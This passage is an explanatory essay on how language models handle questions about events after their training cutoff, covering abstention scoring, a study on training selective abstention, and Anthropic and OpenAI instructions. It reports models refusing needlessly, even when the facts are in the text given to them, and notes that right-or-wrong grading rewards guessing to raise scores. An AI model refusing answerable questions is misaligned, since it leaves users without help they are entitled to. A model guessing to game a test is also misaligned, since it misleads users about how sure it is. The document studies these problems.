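The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering has a better expected score than abstaining when the model is more than 67% sure, so a model that is 69% sure should name Lindqvist, whereas with the correct penalty of 3 it should abstain.

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below that point, but an examiner can vary the threshold. Suppose the examiner multiplies each score by 1 − *t* and averages over every threshold from 0 to 1. A model whose real confidence is *p*, but which acts as though it were *q*, then has an expected score of *pq* − *q*²/2. This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the test rewards honest confidence, as the Brier score does.

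The scheme recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is incomplete. An examiner would have to count "Lindqvist, with a probability of 69%" as either an answer or an abstention, although it is more useful than the name alone or an abstention. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong grading a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

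The argument proves that guessing raises scores on most tests. How much this affects a released model depends on how heavily its developer optimises for those tests. Developers also train models to decline to answer, and some models end up declining even when the answer is in the text they are given.

### Training a model to abstain selectively

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models new facts while discouraging them from inventing answers or refusing needlessly. They used language models and human checkers to create fictional events for the years 2030 to 2035, including a World Cup, a British election and several natural disasters. No model could have learned these events beforehand, and most don't contradict anything in a model's training data.

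The researchers had GPT-4.1 write news articles and questions about the fictional events, then trained three small models on them. For each question, the training data paired a preferred response with a worse one. When the model had been given the relevant fact, the worse response was an outdated answer, an invented answer or an abstention. When the question concerned an unknown person or event, or an overly specific detail, the preferred response was to abstain. These questions made up 40% of the pairs about the fictional events. The researchers also mixed in general training data to preserve the models' other abilities.

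After learning 542 facts, the models answered 65% to 79% of the answerable questions correctly. A separate test had 258 questions the models should have declined. Some were about other events in the same years or later, and others asked for details that no training text contained, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The table shows how often each model abstained.

| Model | Before training | Trained on event data only | With general data added |
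|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

The results are mixed. Llama improved by six questions, which could easily be chance. Gemma abstained on 21 more questions than before, but Olmo abstained on 29 fewer, so learning about some future events made it more likely to invent others.

In the same study, methods that retrieved facts from a database without retraining the model had the opposite problem, abstaining 72.5% of the time and answering only 17.1% of questions correctly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to models abstaining even when they had the relevant facts, but also report that the methods often failed to find those facts, in which case abstaining was the right response. Simpler methods that put the facts directly in the prompt averaged 54% to 63% accuracy, so the models could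 use facts they were given.

The abstention test doesn't require a model to distinguish between a missing record from a well-covered year and a missing record from after its training cutoff. A model that answered "I don't know" in both cases would do well on a test that counts only abstentions. To teach the difference, a developer would need examples in which the preferred response depends on the date of the supposed event.

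### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and apps, so anyone can see how its instructions to Claude about events after its training cutoff have changed. The prompts show what Anthropic wants Claude to do, which may differ from what Claude does.

The first approach was close to estimating. Claude Opus 3's training data ended in August 2023, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024) instructs it to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would when talking to someone from the current date. If told it was 2026, such a person would realise that America had held a presidential election in 2024 and could give odds on the winner. Anthropic kept this wording in the version of May 2026, nearly three years after the data ended.

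By 2025, Anthropic had added more cautious rules. It instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to tell users that it couldn't know about events after its cutoff, and to neither agree with nor deny claims about them. It instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for current events without asking permission, especially when a question concerned a death, election, appointment or major incident. The search rule partly solves the problem of recognising a stale answer, because Claude only has to identify the type of question. Anthropic also warned Sonnet 4.5 against overconfident claims based on a lack of search results, which would be another argument from silence.

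Both 2025 prompts gave the result of the 2024 American election and the date of Donald Trump's inauguration, although both events fell before the prompts' stated cutoff of the end of January 2025. Anthropic may have included them because training data contains little about the last months before a cutoff.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) instructs Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to answer questions about officeholders by naming the last one they knew of, saying that the answer might be outdated, and directing the user to web search. Anthropic also changed "can't know either way" to "often can't know either way", which allows for predictable events such as an eclipse or the end of a fixed term. Opus 4.7 is also instructed to use an available tool before asking the user for missing information.

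The prompt for Claude Opus 5 goes further and describes an event from after the cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) recounts the suspension, explains that Claude knows about it only from this notice, and tells Claude to confirm it if a user asks. Willison (2026) quoted the notice in August and thought it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the controls. Without it, Claude might have denied a true report, as ChatGPT did after the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

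For other late events, Opus 5 "neither confirms nor denies" what it can't verify without search. This prevents false denials, but a model could apply it too broadly. If a user mentions that Lindqvist resigned last week, a well-informed person from May 2026 would probably believe it. Claude can follow both instructions by saying that the report is plausible but that it can't confirm it. If it says only that it can't verify the claim, it gives a plausible report the same reply as an implausible one.

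Supplied facts also go out of date. Between 30 October and 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed the Fable model listed in Opus 5's prompt from 5.1 to 5.2. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, the prompt for an older model, also lists newer models. In the Tom's Guide test, Claude's wrong answer about the newest Claude model closely resembled a passage in the Opus 5 prompt about a restricted preview model. Claude probably relied on its prompt instead of searching, and applied the restriction to newer models too.

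Anthropic doesn't apply these prompts to its API, so other companies that use it to build products on Claude have to supply the date and their own rules for later events.

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave and ranks instructions by how easily users can override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule. Under the April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), context can override a guideline without an explicit request. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. By the same logic, a user who writes "just the name, please" might implicitly permit the model to leave out "probably", though not to lie. The October 2025 version includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. These passages set a general priority,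 whereas Anthropic's prompts give a procedure for questions about events after the cutoff.

### One question, three answers

Each policy can produce a good or a bad answer to the question about the finance minister. In the table, the model has data up to June 2026 and has the current date, December 2027. In the last row, its search results show that Jonas Brandt has replaced Lindqvist.

| Policy | Poor answer | Better answer |
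|---|---|---|
| Abstain | "I can't answer questions about current events." | "I don't know who holds the post today, because my information ends in June 2026. The ministry's website should list the minister." |
| Estimate | "The finance minister is Maria Lindqvist." | "Maria Lindqvist held the post in June 2026. There's about a 70% chance that she still does, based on how long finance ministers usually serve." |
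| Search | "I searched, and it's Maria Lindqvist," based on an undated page | "Jonas Brandt, according to the ministry's website, which was updated on 3 December 2027. He replaced Maria Lindqvist in March." |

The better estimate separates what the model learned from what it inferred. A user who doubts the 70% can still rely on the first sentence, and someone who knows an election took place in 2027 can revise the second. "As far as I know, she is still the minister" is worse because it suggests the model has information from after June 2026. A standard warning that "this may be outdated" doesn't help much if the model attaches it to every answer, even those about facts that rarely change, such as the capital of France.

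A single answer can combine estimating and abstaining. If Lindqvist's government had to face an election in 2027 and was far behind in the polls, the model could reply that she has probably left office and that it doesn't know who replaced her. It can be fairly confident of the first claim, but any name it gave for her successor would be a guess.

Whether 69% is enough depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does *c* units of harm and a right one does *g* units of good, answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above *c*/(*c* + *g*). In a pub quiz that bans searching, a wrong answer may do about as much harm as a right one does good. The threshold is then 50%, so the model should name Lindqvist. In a formal letter, the wrong name might do nine times as much harm as the right name does good. The threshold is then 90%, so the model should search. If it can't,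 it can address the letter to "the Minister of Finance", which is correct whoever holds the post.

In a legal notice that is valid only if it names the right person, a wrong name might do 999 times as much harm as the right name does good. The model would then need to be at least 99.9% confident before giving a name, and a single news article found by search might not justify that confidence. The model should check an official register, or leave the name blank and explain why.

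Anthropic applies similar caution to children's medicines in the prompt for Opus 5. When someone who isn't a health professional asks about an over-the-counter dose for a child, Claude is to search for the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory and should direct the person to the dosing chart on the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Doses on labels seldom change, so the main concern is the harm a wrong dose could do. Even if Claude remembered the right dose 95% of the time, that would not be reliable enough for a small child.
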